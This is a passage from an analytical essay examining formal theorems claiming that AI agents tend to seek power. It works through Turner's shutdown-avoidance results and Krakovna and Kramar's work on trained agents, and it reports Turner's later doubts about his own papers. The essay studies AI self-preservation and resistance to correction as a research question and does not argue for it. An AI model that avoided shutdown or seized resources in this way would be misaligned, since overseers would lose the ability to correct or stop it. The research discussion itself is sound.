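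Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue that a powerful AI would have reason to take Earth's useful resources even though space contains far more energy. They are answering people who expect the AI to leave humanity alone because of that abundance. To show that the AI would ignore us, one would have to show that stripping Earth uses more resources than it yields, and they think this implausible for a planet whose land receives about ten million joules of sunlight per square metre per day. Likewise, the agent trades with humans for as long as trading yields more than taking.

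Their example, the Bit Universe, is more dramatic than the theorem. Each region is a row of $m$ bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit from 0 to 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions start with at least $m$ zeros between them, every optimal plan burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region the agent doesn't care about. In a region it does care about, the agent turns nearly every 0 into a 1 or burns it, so that region is no more likely to stay as it was.

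The theorem itself guarantees only one resource-producing action. The wholesale stripping follows from the rules of the Bit Universe, where every bit is fuel and more fuel is always useful. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious, and I think they are right. The useful lesson is that an agent's indifference to humans does not protect them. But the model does not show how many goals are indifferent to us, and it hardly deals with survival, because the agent stands outside the universe it acts on and can't die unless the modeller adds a special rule. The agent is also more or less omniscient.

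### Measuring power before choosing a goal

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* deals with survival and does count goals. It uses a Markov decision process, the standard model of choice in reinforcement learning, where AI systems learn from rewards. The model has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities that an action in one state leads to another. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. Alexander Turner and his co-authors first describe what the agent can do, without specifying any rewards, and then ask which of these things would be best under various goals.

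A visit distribution describes one such possibility. It records how much time the agent spends in each state if it starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$, with later steps counting for less:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right]$$

Here $\gamma$, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience, and $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state the agent is in at time $t$ and 0 for the rest. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent moves immediately from its starting state to state $a$ and stays there, the discounted sum of these lists has 1 for the starting state and $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$ for $a$. Multiplying each entry by the reward of its state and adding the results gives the total value of the policy. The highest total the agent can reach from $s$ under reward function $R$ is the optimal value,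 $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$.

The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The measure, which Turner and his co-authors write in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, is an average of optimal value over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

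The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent cannot control it. The fraction in front rescales the total so that a reward of 1 at every later step comes to 1, whatever the discount rate.

In a simple example, an agent has two buttons. One shuts it down permanently, and the other takes it to a junction where it chooses between two permanent outcomes, $a$ and $b$. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. The reward for shutdown averages 1/2, so shutdown has a POWER of 1/2. At the junction, the agent can choose the outcome with the larger reward, which averages 2/3, so the junction has a POWER of 2/3. With $n$ outcomes beyond the junction, its POWER would be $n/(n+1)$.

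These values depend on the distribution. If $\mathcal{D}$ contained only the goal of being shut down, shutdown would have the highest POWER of any state. Turner and his co-authors therefore needed a way to say that the junction offers more power without assuming what the agent is likely to want.

### What "most reward functions" means

They did it by shuffling rewards. Take any reward function and reassign its rewards to the states in every possible way. The resulting family of reward functions is called its orbit. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, within every orbit, at least as many members favour it as oppose it. In symbols, $f_1 \geq_{\text{most}} f_2$ means that for every distribution $\mathcal{D}$

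$$\#\{\mathcal{D}' \text{ in the orbit of } \mathcal{D} : f_1(\mathcal{D}') > f_2(\mathcal{D}')\} \;\geq\; \#\{\mathcal{D}' \text{ in the orbit of } \mathcal{D} : f_1(\mathcal{D}') < f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}$$

The definition also covers individual goals, because a single reward function counts as a distribution with all its weight on that function. Turner and his co-authors compare the definition to a vote among the members of the orbit.

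In the example with two buttons, suppose that only the final outcome's reward counts and that the three rewards are 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign them:

| Shutdown | $a$ | $b$ | Best final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shutdown |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shutdown |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | $a$ |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | $a$ |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | $b$ |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | $b$ |

Shutdown is best in two of the six, so four favour staying on. Any other three distinct rewards give the same count. With $n$ outcomes besides shutdown there are $(n+1)!$ assignments, and the highest reward falls on shutdown in $n!$ of them. The share that favours shutdown is therefore

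$$\frac{n!}{(n+1)!} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

If shutdown is one of 100 possible outcomes, it is best for one assignment in a hundred. This follows from the number of outcomes and doesn't require the agent to fear death or value its own existence.

The count describes a family of possible goals, and it supports a forecast only if someone picks a goal from that family at random. Take a reward function that gives 1 for shutdown and 0 for anything else. Its orbit has three members, two of which favour staying on, so the theorem holds for it. An engineer who wants a machine to shut down on request will deliberately choose the third. Turner and his co-authors concede in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others, but they argue that designers who try to write good reward functions may still find it hard to avoid those that encourage harmful power-seeking.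 They may be right, but counting permutations gives no evidence for this claim about engineering.

### The two main results

One result concerns keeping options open, and it holds at every discount rate. Suppose the agent is in state $s$ and can take action $a$ or action $a'$. Let $\mathcal{F}_a$ be the set of visit distributions available if it takes $a$, and $\mathcal{F}_{a'}$ the set available if it takes $a'$. Suppose we can relabel the states, by swapping some of them in pairs, so that everything in $\mathcal{F}_{a'}$ turns into something in $\mathcal{F}_a$. In other words, for everything the agent could do after $a'$, it could do something of exactly the same shape after $a$. Then

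$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma) \;\geq_{\text{most}}\; \mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a',\gamma)$$

where $\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma)$ is the probability that $a$ is optimal. Action $a$ also tends to lead to states with more POWER. There are side conditions, for instance that the agent can't come back to $s$ after taking $a'$.

The proof uses the same swap. Exchanging the rewards of the paired states turns any reward function that makes $a'$ strictly better than $a$ into one that makes $a$ strictly better than $a'$. No two reward functions turn into the same one, so at least as many reward functions make $a$ strictly better as make $a'$ strictly better.

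The other result concerns very patient agents, which care only about their average reward in the long run. For such an agent, all that matters is where it ends up: a state it can stay in for ever, or a cycle of states it can keep repeating. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of these long-run outcomes. If $D$ contains a relabelled copy of $D'$, and neither set overlaps with the remaining outcomes, then

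$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(D,\text{average}) \;\geq_{\text{most}}\; \mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(D',\text{average})$$

So patient agents tend to end up in the larger set. A corollary applies this to shutdown. If the agent can reach several states where it could stay forever, then for most reward functions it is optimal not to end up in any particular one of them. An agent can pass through most states on the way to something better, but it can't leave shutdown, so to avoid ending up there it must never enter it. The paper illustrates this with a position in the video game Pac-Man where moving left would run into a ghost. Even if we replace the game's usual scoring with other ways of assigning rewards to states, most assignments make it best to go right, because thousands of long-run outcomes lie in that direction.

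Optimal policies do not seek POWER by definition, and the paper contains a counterexample. The agent can go to a place from which it can reach three final outcomes, or to one from which it can reach only two of those three. Under uniform random rewards, the first place has POWER 3/4 and the second has 2/3. Yet the second place is the better choice two times in three, because it is on the direct route to two of the outcomes, and going through the first place wastes time when the agent wants one of those two.

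These proofs largely leave out resources. Turner and his co-authors conjecture, by extrapolation, that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they write that they "do not yet formally understand" whether or when POWER-seeking disempowers others. POWER measures how well one agent can achieve a range of goals, so one agent's POWER can rise without anyone else's falling. The theorems therefore support a version of Goal Pursuit for ideal agents, but only with respect to survival and keeping options open, and they do not prove Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

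### Which environments do the theorems cover?

The abstract refers to "certain environmental symmetries". In a 2021 online discussion, a reader objected that the paper never gave a reasonably simple description of the environments with these symmetries, or explained why results about them were useful. He had spent more than forty hours on successive versions of the paper and counted about nineteen non-trivial definitions. He warned against citing it as a formal proof of a core argument for AI risk.

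His counterexample was a one-way street with five places to park. A car can park where it is or drive on to the next place, but it can't reverse, and the last place is equivalent to shutdown. Suppose the driver is very patient and the five rewards are all different. At the first place, the best place is still ahead for four-fifths of the reward assignments. The share is three-quarters at the second place and two-thirds at the third, so driving on is optimal for most reward assignments at all three. But driving on always leaves fewer places available, so it gives up power. With uniform random rewards, POWER falls from 5/6 at the first place to 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and finally 1/2.

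Turner replied that most of these drivers still avoid the last place, which is the best spot for only one assignment in five. He also gave a general rule that an action tends to be both optimal and power-seeking if its long-run outcomes include a copy of the alternative's and the two sets don't overlap. On the street the sets do overlap, because a driver who stays at the first place can still reach every place further on. He agreed that the paper ought to explain this. The published version calls a choice between non-overlapping sets of outcomes a "fork in the road" and suggests that forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

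I think the reader was right about the paper's presentation and Turner was right about shutdown. The condition also matters for the other usual instrumental goals. After shutdown, an agent can no longer do anything it could do while running. An agent that stops to earn money, however, can usually still pursue most of what it could have pursued directly, so earning money is worthwhile only if it helps enough to make up for the delay. The theorems are therefore more informative about self-preservation than about acquiring resources, though writers often cite them for both.

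Randomness can also keep the theorem from applying, because the relabelled copy has to match exactly, including every probability. The same reader imagined a Pac-Man game in which a ghost moves at random. Running into a ghost leads with certainty to one particular "game over" screen, but a player who dodges it can't be certain of reaching any particular final screen, so the outcomes no longer match. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* acknowledges that irregular randomness can make its requirement hard to satisfy, and leaves "almost similar" sets of outcomes to future work. The player probably still has an incentive to stay alive, but support for that claim has to come from somewhere other than the theorem.

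The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the model distinguished ten kinds of shutdown, and the agent could choose among them, shutdown would be best for ten assignments in twelve, since the only other outcomes are $a$ and $b$. The reader generalised this point by adding a complete log of the agent's actions to every state. If the log keeps recording button presses after they stop having any effect, a disabled agent can produce as many different logs as a working one, and every state has the same POWER under independent random rewards. Turner agreed that in such a model most goals favour no particular kind of action, unless one restricts which goals to consider. He added that the goals people want to give machines are much more structured than random preferences over logs. That is plausible, but it replaces a claim about most goals with a claim about the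 goals people want to give machines.

Tarsney concludes that results resting on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment can give only limited support to Bostrom's thesis, which is about a wide range of both.

### Dropping optimality

Real agents rarely find the best policy or see the full state of the world, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* does not assume that they do either. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli represent a decision procedure as a function $p(X \mid \theta)$, the probability that the agent chooses an outcome from the set $X$ when its parameter is $\theta$. The parameter can be a reward function or any other setting that affects the choice.

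Let $A$ contain only shutdown and $B$ contain the other outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if some permutation of the parameter redirects it to $B$ whenever it would otherwise favour $A$. It is $n$-retargetable if $n$ permutations do this and never produce the same new parameter twice. In that case, within every orbit,

$$\#\{\theta' : p(B\mid\theta') > p(A\mid\theta')\} \;\geq\; n \cdot \#\{\theta' : p(B\mid\theta') < p(A\mid\theta')\}$$

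It follows that at least $n/(n+1)$ of the parameters in each orbit make $B$ at least as likely as $A$. The example with two buttons is 2-retargetable, because one can swap shutdown's reward with that of $a$ or $b$. The earlier paper had proved only that at least as many reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one, and had left open whether this ratio grows in proportion to the larger set's relative size. Turner and Tadepalli prove that it does, so if one set has 500 times as many options as another, at least 500 times as many reward functions favour it.

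Their list of decision procedures is surprisingly broad. It includes:

- agents that maximise expected utility, and agents that minimise it
- "Boltzmann-rational" agents, which choose better outcomes with higher probability but sometimes make mistakes
- satisficers, which pick at random among the outcomes that are good enough
- agents that look at a few random options and take the best.

With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses shutdown 99.3% of the time in the two cases where shutdown has the reward of 10, and almost never in the other four. A satisficer that accepts any reward of at least 3 always avoids shutdown in two cases and chooses it half the time in the other four. The theorem still holds for the satisficer, because an even split doesn't count against staying on.

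Averaged over the six cases, each of these agents shuts down exactly a third of the time. So does an agent that ignores its rewards and picks an outcome at random, which Turner and Tadepalli also count as retargetable. The theorem is therefore very robust, but its result depends little on intelligent pursuit of a goal. An agent that always picks the worst outcome "tends to seek power" just as strongly as one that always picks the best, because two of the three outcomes require staying on. Bostrom argued that capable agents would see that survival helps them. The theorem's conclusion holds without that insight, so it can't be evidence that capable agents would have it.

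An agent's capability affects which outcomes it can reach. The paper's main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that is hard for AI because it rarely gives any reward. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the reward for items in other rooms doesn't change its behaviour. A better explorer such as Go-Explore can reach many rooms, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to leave the first room under most settings of the reward. They speculate that impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, since an algorithm is useful partly because people can direct it to different tasks.

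The theorem's prediction also depends on what the parameter ranks. Suppose the player has five possible moves at the start of the game, and every move except climbing down kills it. If the parameter gives a value to each final outcome, most settings make the player climb down, because nearly all the outcomes require it to be alive. If the parameter instead gives a value to each immediate move, four-fifths of the settings make the player choose a fatal one, so the same theorem predicts death. Turner and Tadepalli regard agents of the second kind as less worrying but also less useful. Anyone who applies the theorem to a trained system has to say which kind of agent the system is.

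The central theorem doesn't require a Markov decision process or even a finite world, but Turner and Tadepalli could not see how to apply it to partially observable worlds with infinitely many states. They also describe the step from their theorem to advanced AI as speculation. That step assumes that training an agent with different rewards would give it correspondingly different goals. They caution in a footnote that reward modifies a network during training but doesn't necessarily become the network's goal. Turner later developed this doubt much further.

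### Goals that training leaves open

Training a system until it behaves well rules out many of the goals in an orbit. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether the incentive to avoid shutdown remains after this training.

"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. CoinRun, a simple video game, shows why this set can contain more than one goal. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fitted "reach the coin" and "reach the end" equally well. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

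Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Training never rewarded or punished anything in the states ahead, so one can shuffle the rewards of those states without leaving the training-compatible set. The agent receives the reward for shutdown, $r_{\text{term}}$, only once. It can collect the reward of a recurrent state, $r_{\text{rec}}$, again and again, because it can keep returning there. Let $V$ be the number of visits it can expect to make to that state, with later visits counting for less. If shutdown is optimal, then

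$$\gamma\, r_{\text{term}} \;\geq\; \gamma\, r_{\text{rec}} V \;>\; \gamma\, r_{\text{rec}}$$

provided that $V$ is greater than 1. Shutdown must therefore carry the higher reward. Now swap the two rewards. The agent can collect the higher one more than once by staying on, so shutdown is no longer optimal. If there are $n$ suitable recurrent states, each goal that favours shutdown yields $n$ different goals that favour staying on, and at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

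A more patient agent has more alternatives to shutdown that meet the condition on $V$. If the agent reaches a recurrent state after $k$ steps and then stays there, $V = \gamma^{k-1}/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount rate of 0.9, any such state within 22 steps meets the condition, while with a discount rate of 0.5, only a state one step away does.

The paper ends with a list of six simplifying assumptions, and its result depends heavily on some of them. One is that all rewards are non-negative. If every state instead carried the same small penalty, an agent would incur it once by shutting down and repeatedly by staying on, so it would choose to shut down. Another is that the agent cannot get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training. This guarantees that shuffling the new rewards leaves its training record unchanged, but it also means that training has no direct bearing on what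 happens next.

I find it hardest to accept the assumption that the agent's goal is drawn at random from the compatible set, with every goal equally likely. CoinRun is evidence against it, because a random assignment of rewards to unfamiliar states would have made the agent wander off to some arbitrary spot, but it ran to the end of the level, as it had learned to do in training. Learned behaviour carries over to new situations in patterns that could make a system more or less willing to shut down than the theorem predicts. A system that had complied with a thousand shutdown requests might well comply with the next one in a setting it had never seen. Krakovna and Kramar say they would like to see further work on how likely their assumptions are to hold.

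### Assumptions and conclusions compared

| Result | What it assumes | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | A perfect planner; regions that affect each other only through resources; little or no concern for one region; resources there that pay for themselves and help enough elsewhere | Every optimal plan produces some resources in that region |
| *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* | A finite, fully observable world; an optimal policy; rewards that depend on states; one set of options that contains an exact relabelled copy of another, with further conditions on overlap | For most permutations of any reward function, the larger set of options is at least as likely to be optimal; very patient agents tend to avoid shutdown |
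| *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* | A decision procedure that $n$ distinct permutations of its parameter can redirect from one set of outcomes to another | At least $n/(n+1)$ of the permutations make the second set at least as likely as the first |
| Krakovna and Kramar | An agent that learns a goal; a random draw from the goals compatible with training; finitely many states and actions; non-negative rewards; high patience; no way back to the states seen in training | At least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown in a new situation, where $n$ is the number of suitable recurrent states |

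## What the theorems' lead author later said against them

Alexander Turner was the lead author of two of these four papers, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* and its sequel on retargetable decision-makers. By 2024 he thought the first could mislead people about trained AI systems, and he wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting it. Skeptics can quote him to good effect, but how far this supports them depends on which claim he gave up, and his statements over the years concern more than one claim.

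### A cautious paper and a bold thesis

In the conclusion of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and his co-authors caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, that agents often can't observe everything relevant to their task, and that the results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent AI would seek power. Elsewhere they are more confident, and call optimal policies a reasonable way to formalise "highly intelligent agents". They prove nothing about learned policies but expect their main conclusions to carry over, and they point out that reinforcement learning researchers are always trying to bring learned policies closer to the optimum.

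In September 2021 Turner discussed the paper on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk. He thought his work on power was informative about both the goals designers specify and the goals systems end up with, since it could describe what maximising either kind of goal would be like. But he already thought that maximising an objective was an unnatural way to think about the kind of AI people want, and not a very good description of humans either. He also said that designers could easily use a webcam to specify the goal of seeing red forever, but that a system they trained on that goal might not pursue it. He later made a similar objection to his own paper, though in 2021 he offered the point as a reason to worry about AI.

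Nine months later, Turner (2022) made a much bolder claim in the abstract of his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that most agent goals conflict with ours, and that his theorems therefore suggest an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". Some of his added confidence was justified, because the thesis includes the results that don't assume optimality, but none of the theorems establishes how many goals conflict with human ones.

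In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), Turner partly explains the tone by saying he fought to keep the thesis focused on "the sharp dangers of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). But he was already losing faith in the standard arguments for those dangers. He writes on his website, TurnTrout, that he and his collaborator Quintin Pope noticed "glaring problems" in them in early 2022, some months before he submitted the thesis. So the abstract is poor evidence of what he believed even shortly afterwards.

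### The argument with Richard Ngo

While Turner was still developing the theory, the AI researcher Richard Ngo told him in an online discussion that it was about the wrong thing.

Turner had claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong convergent instrumental goals. He argued that reward usually adds up over time, so an agent that has found a way to get reward does well to stay safe and keep getting it. Ngo answered that this depends on how the agent is created. A highly intelligent planner with no goals yet would probably develop such instrumental goals if it were trained on a random reward function. But a newly initialised neural network trained on a random reward function would probably get stuck early on at mediocre behaviour and never form the concept of a goal. Ngo also thought that, because developers choose what to train a network on as it becomes more capable, they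 might end up with intelligent systems that lack whatever large-scale ambition requires.

Turner agreed that the path matters and said he had been talking about optimal policies. Ngo replied that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. The optimal policy for a human would be the arrangement of neurons that maximizes reproductive fitness, and a person with that brain would probably be born knowing an enormous amount. This doesn't help predict what actual people do.

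Turner defended studying optimal policies. He said that some training algorithms provably converge to the optimal policy, but conceded that nobody uses them for serious tasks. He argued that anyone who expects a system to be safe on realistic training paths but unsafe at the optimum should have a strong explanation of why. He also thought a simplified model was a reasonable place to start, as when a physicist treats a cow as a sphere and then asks which differences from real cows matter. Ngo replied that Turner's cow was also infinitely heavy, so the model predicted a black hole when the question was how a cow rolls downhill. He said that finding the optimal policy for anything like the real world would take infinite computation, and compared such policies to a "cheat sheet" rather than to skill.

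Turner's best reply was that a capable agent can be expected to notice what humans notice. He couldn't predict Garry Kasparov's opening move, but he could predict that Kasparov wouldn't let him give checkmate in two moves. Similarly, humans can see that an agent would achieve most goals better if it stayed on, so a superintelligent agent would see it too. This argument works for agents that aren't optimal. However, it draws more on Bostrom's point about means-ends reasoning than on the theorem, and it assumes that the agent has goals like the ones the theorem counts.

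Ngo ended by disputing that assumption. After training, he said, an agent acts on whatever goals it has learned, and these may be distributed very differently from the possible reward functions. He suggested that networks might easily learn to follow rules but rarely learn to plan for consequences. Training on almost any reward function would then produce a rule-follower that scored well and had no convergent instrumental goals. Turner called this an important part of the story but remained "highly skeptical" that his idealised theory made anyone's reasoning worse.

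He later added a note to the discussion saying that Ngo had been "very right", that he himself had been "very wrong", and that not listening was "a serious error" that had made his work much less influential. He still thought the theorems were interesting as results about the utility functions a planning agent might represent internally, but not as results about optimal policies for a reward function.

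### What reward does to a network

Turner set out the technical reason in a 2022 essay called *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. In reinforcement learning, a program scores what a network does and then adjusts the network's parameters. In a simple version of current methods, the adjustment after the network takes action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\, A(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

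Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network takes the action, and $\alpha$ sets the overall step size. The last factor is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. The advantage, $A$, measures how much better the action turned out than expected. Reward enters only through $A$, where it affects how far the parameters move and whether the action becomes more or less likely. In a warning above his old posts on TurnTrout, Turner therefore compares reward to a learning rate that varies from one piece of data to the next.

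Suppose a network has a single parameter, $\theta$, which starts at 0, and stays on with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is initially 50%. It stays on, and the advantage is 1. With $\alpha$ set to 1, the parameter rises to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. If the advantage had been 4, the parameter would have risen to 2 and the probability to 88%. In both cases training changes the parameter, but the network may contain no representation of reward.

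This matters most for actions the network never takes during training. Suppose shutting down would earn a reward of 1,000, but the network never does it. The optimal policy is to shut down at once, but training has not reinforced shutting down. Moving the 1,000 to another outcome the network never reaches would change the optimal policy but not the trained network. The power-seeking theorem for optimal policies relies on moving rewards between outcomes in this way.

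Reward still shapes behaviour, and Turner accepts that trained networks often act in ways that increase it. But he argues that you can't tell from a high score which goal produced it, if any did. He describes an example on TurnTrout, in which a network that steered a mouse through mazes seemed drawn both to the cheese and to the right-hand side of the maze. He could make it ignore the cheese by altering its internal activations, and he and his collaborators could often send it to a place they chose by setting just one of them. So this network did have something like goals, though more than one, and the experimenters could redirect it without changing the reward.

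In a memo he wrote in 2024 and later published on TurnTrout, Turner goes further, saying that nobody has ever used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally seeks to maximise reward. That was a claim about the systems of the time, and the update formula doesn't establish it. The formula shows that a network need not adopt reward as its goal, but it still could. Turner gives what he considers the strongest opposing argument: human brains also learn by reinforcement, and people often come to care about something closely tied to that reinforcement.

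A reader of the memo objected that Turner had changed the subject. Turner calls a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "nonsense" for describing reinforcement learning as the creation of reward-seekers, but sets aside systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own. The reader thought DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and practises inside that model, was closer to what Bostrom had in mind than the methods used to fine-tune chatbots. This is a fair objection to the word "nonsense". If an agent did choose its actions by predicting rewards and planning to get more of them, the 2021 theorem would come much closer to describing it.

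### From wasted effort to talk of retraction

In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Turner criticized his own priorities. He wrote that he should have stopped working on power-seeking "way earlier", and that he kept to problems with clear boundaries because proving new theorems felt good. In the comments, a reader asked why he should have stopped, since a better understanding of power-seeking seemed useful. Turner replied by asking the reader to imagine people one day saying that nobody would have solved AI alignment without his work on power-seeking. He found that hard to picture, though he admitted this kind of test can make any research look small.

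The reader found it quite plausible that researchers might build on Turner's definitions to make systems that seek power only within some safe set of options. The reader had also often recommended the paper to researchers at DeepMind, because a formal conference paper was a much better reference for them than *The Basic AI Drives*. This second defence is awkward in hindsight, because Turner later regretted the impression the paper made on readers like these.

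NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the sequel in 2022. Turner wrote on TurnTrout that both papers confuse reward with what an agent wants, the first "super strongly" and the sequel "less hard". He attributed the difference partly to the sequel dealing with utility functions and learned policies, and partly to edits he had made since noticing the mistake. He said the sequel "actually has a shot" at applying to realistic agents. Even so, whenever he imagined posting it, he had felt that sharing the result would "just make it worse", because he thought the usual worries about utility maximisation were subtly misguided.

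By then he had also added disclaimers to the first paper, and he thought they made it "at least passable". The caution in the paper's 2021 conclusion was that learned policies fall short of the optimum. The disclaimers concern a different problem, that even a network with a perfect score might not want reward.

His harshest words are in the 2024 memo, where he writes that he "misdirected thousands of hours" on proving power-seeking theorems because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers. Most of the memo is about a different argument, that training will tend to produce AI systems that conceal their real goals because there are more such systems than honest ones. But in a footnote he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cites both of his papers.

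The memo's main example shows what is wrong with counting. Researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 problems right is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000 - 992} \approx 2.75 \times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$$

Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to most other problems. If counting them predicted the result of training, the network should have failed on new sums, but it learned to add. Training evidently favours some functions strongly over others.

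The example is a strong reason not to infer what a network will do from what most functions do. It applies less directly to Turner's theorems, which count reward functions, because developers choose those before training starts. His footnote is therefore slightly too harsh on the papers, and it treats two separate problems as one. Developers don't pick reward functions at random, and networks might learn goals other than their reward, but fixing either problem would not fix the other.

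Another participant in a discussion with Ngo had defended counting with an analogy. We can be very confident that a distant Earth-sized planet doesn't have the same map as Earth, although nobody supposes that planets get their coastlines by a random draw from all possible maps. The participant thought that, for similar reasons, the burden of proof should fall on people who expect AI to be fine by default. Ngo answered that we don't understand possible goals nearly well enough to say that all but a very small region of them lead to disaster. The analogy also depends on there being nothing in a planet's formation that favours Earth's coastline. Developers do try to steer training towards the behaviour they want, and the addition example shows that training can hit a very small target. Neither example shows how reliably training can produce a system that accepts being shut down.

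Turner posted the passage about retraction on TurnTrout in October 2024. He said he felt "conflicted" and "stuck". He did not want the first paper to lead people to think that optimal policies are useful in practice for predicting whether reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking systems.

### What he did not take back

In the same passage, Turner says he is happy and proud looking back on his thesis and the 281 theorems he proved. In his comments on the sequel, he says he still likes the first paper and thinks it is well written "within its scope". So anyone who says he found the theorems false is misreporting him.

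His main point is that the first paper's theorems don't show what trained systems will do. He was more hopeful about the sequel, which he called informative about decision-makers that "care about things", such as how many diamonds or paperclips a decision will lead to. To apply its counting to an AI system this way, one would have to show that the system chooses between outcomes by what it expects them to contain, then work out which outcomes it distinguishes and how training affects its ranking of them. The maze experiment is a small step toward this because it shows that a trained network can have redirectable goals. However, a mouse that prefers one corner of a maze has no reason to seek power.

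Turner has not said that instrumental convergence is false. His research page still illustrates it with animals, which must stay alive to find food or impress a mate. The dangers he lists in the memo include people turning AI models into agents and telling them to complete large projects. The instructions then supply the goal, and the means-end reasoning behind Omohundro's chess robot could apply without any theorem about reward. He also says it is reasonable to keep testing models for power-seeking and to act decisively if it appears.

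He rejects the idea that the AI training of early 2024, which was mostly text prediction followed by light fine-tuning on human feedback, would produce power-seeking on its own. His memo explicitly excludes systems trained to be autonomous agents, a kind of training that has since become common. In September 2024 he added that he no longer felt "doomy" about the technical side of AI alignment and that he thought most of the remaining risk came from misuse. A skeptic can fairly quote this as his opinion, but it rests on much more than his view of the theorems.

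### How much an author's doubts prove

Turner's change of mind doesn't affect the proofs or whether a given system meets their assumptions. It still gives outsiders some evidence, because he knows the assumptions better than most people and was criticising work that had made him well known. But his authority is greatest on what the papers prove. Other researchers may know as much as he does about whether trained networks acquire goals, and which ones, because that is a question about deep learning.

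A skeptic who thinks his opinion in 2024 should settle the matter also has to explain why his opposite opinion in June 2022 shouldn't have. The better reason to prefer the later view is his argument for it, which anyone can check. He is right that the update formula uses reward only to adjust parameters, and that the first paper is about policies that are optimal for a reward function.

Turner's argument does not affect all the formal results equally. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, lists the four papers together as power-seeking theorems, but the one by Benson-Tilsen and Soares involves no training. They give their agent a utility function directly, so the objection about reward doesn't apply, and a critic has to ask instead whether anyone will build such an agent. Krakovna and Kramar published their result after Turner's essay, and it meets part of his objection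 because they count goals that a trained agent might have learned. But they still assume that the agent has learned a goal, and the addition example is a reason to doubt their assumption that all those goals are equally likely.

Turner also speaks only for himself. The 2021 paper has four other authors, including Tadepalli, who co-wrote the sequel, and they might not share his regrets.

The lead author's objection is a good reply to defenders of the case for catastrophe who cite the 2021 paper as proof that reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking systems. It is not a reply to Bostrom, whose argument is about what would be useful to an agent that already has a goal.

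## Restatements in decision theory: how much of the thesis survives

Bostrom starts from an agent that already has a goal, so anyone can test his thesis without a theory of how training works. Gallow, Sharadin and Tarsney have each done so. They grant that a capable agent might want anything, and ask what follows about the means it would choose. This approach suits a critic who thinks they should rebut the most defensible version of the thesis. The critic states the thesis exactly, works out which parts follow, and argues with those.

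### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. Like Thorstad, he distinguishes the claim that resources or power would be useful to an agent from the claim that the agent would pursue them, and he tests only the second.

Some people told him that a superintelligence could get such things cheaply, and so would be more likely to pursue them. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say what is cheap for Sia without assuming something about her desires. But "cheap" can also mean using little of the time or energy she could spend on something else, and greater intelligence plausibly does reduce how much of these she needs.

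In the model, a "world" is a complete history of the universe, and Sia's desires give each world $W$ a number $D(W)$. Gallow draws the numbers at random, under three conditions:

- The expected number is the same for every world.
- A world is as likely to score a given amount above that expectation as below it.
- How much Sia likes one world is no clue to how much she likes another.

Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected utility,

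$$EU(A) = \sum_W P_A(W)\, D(W)$$
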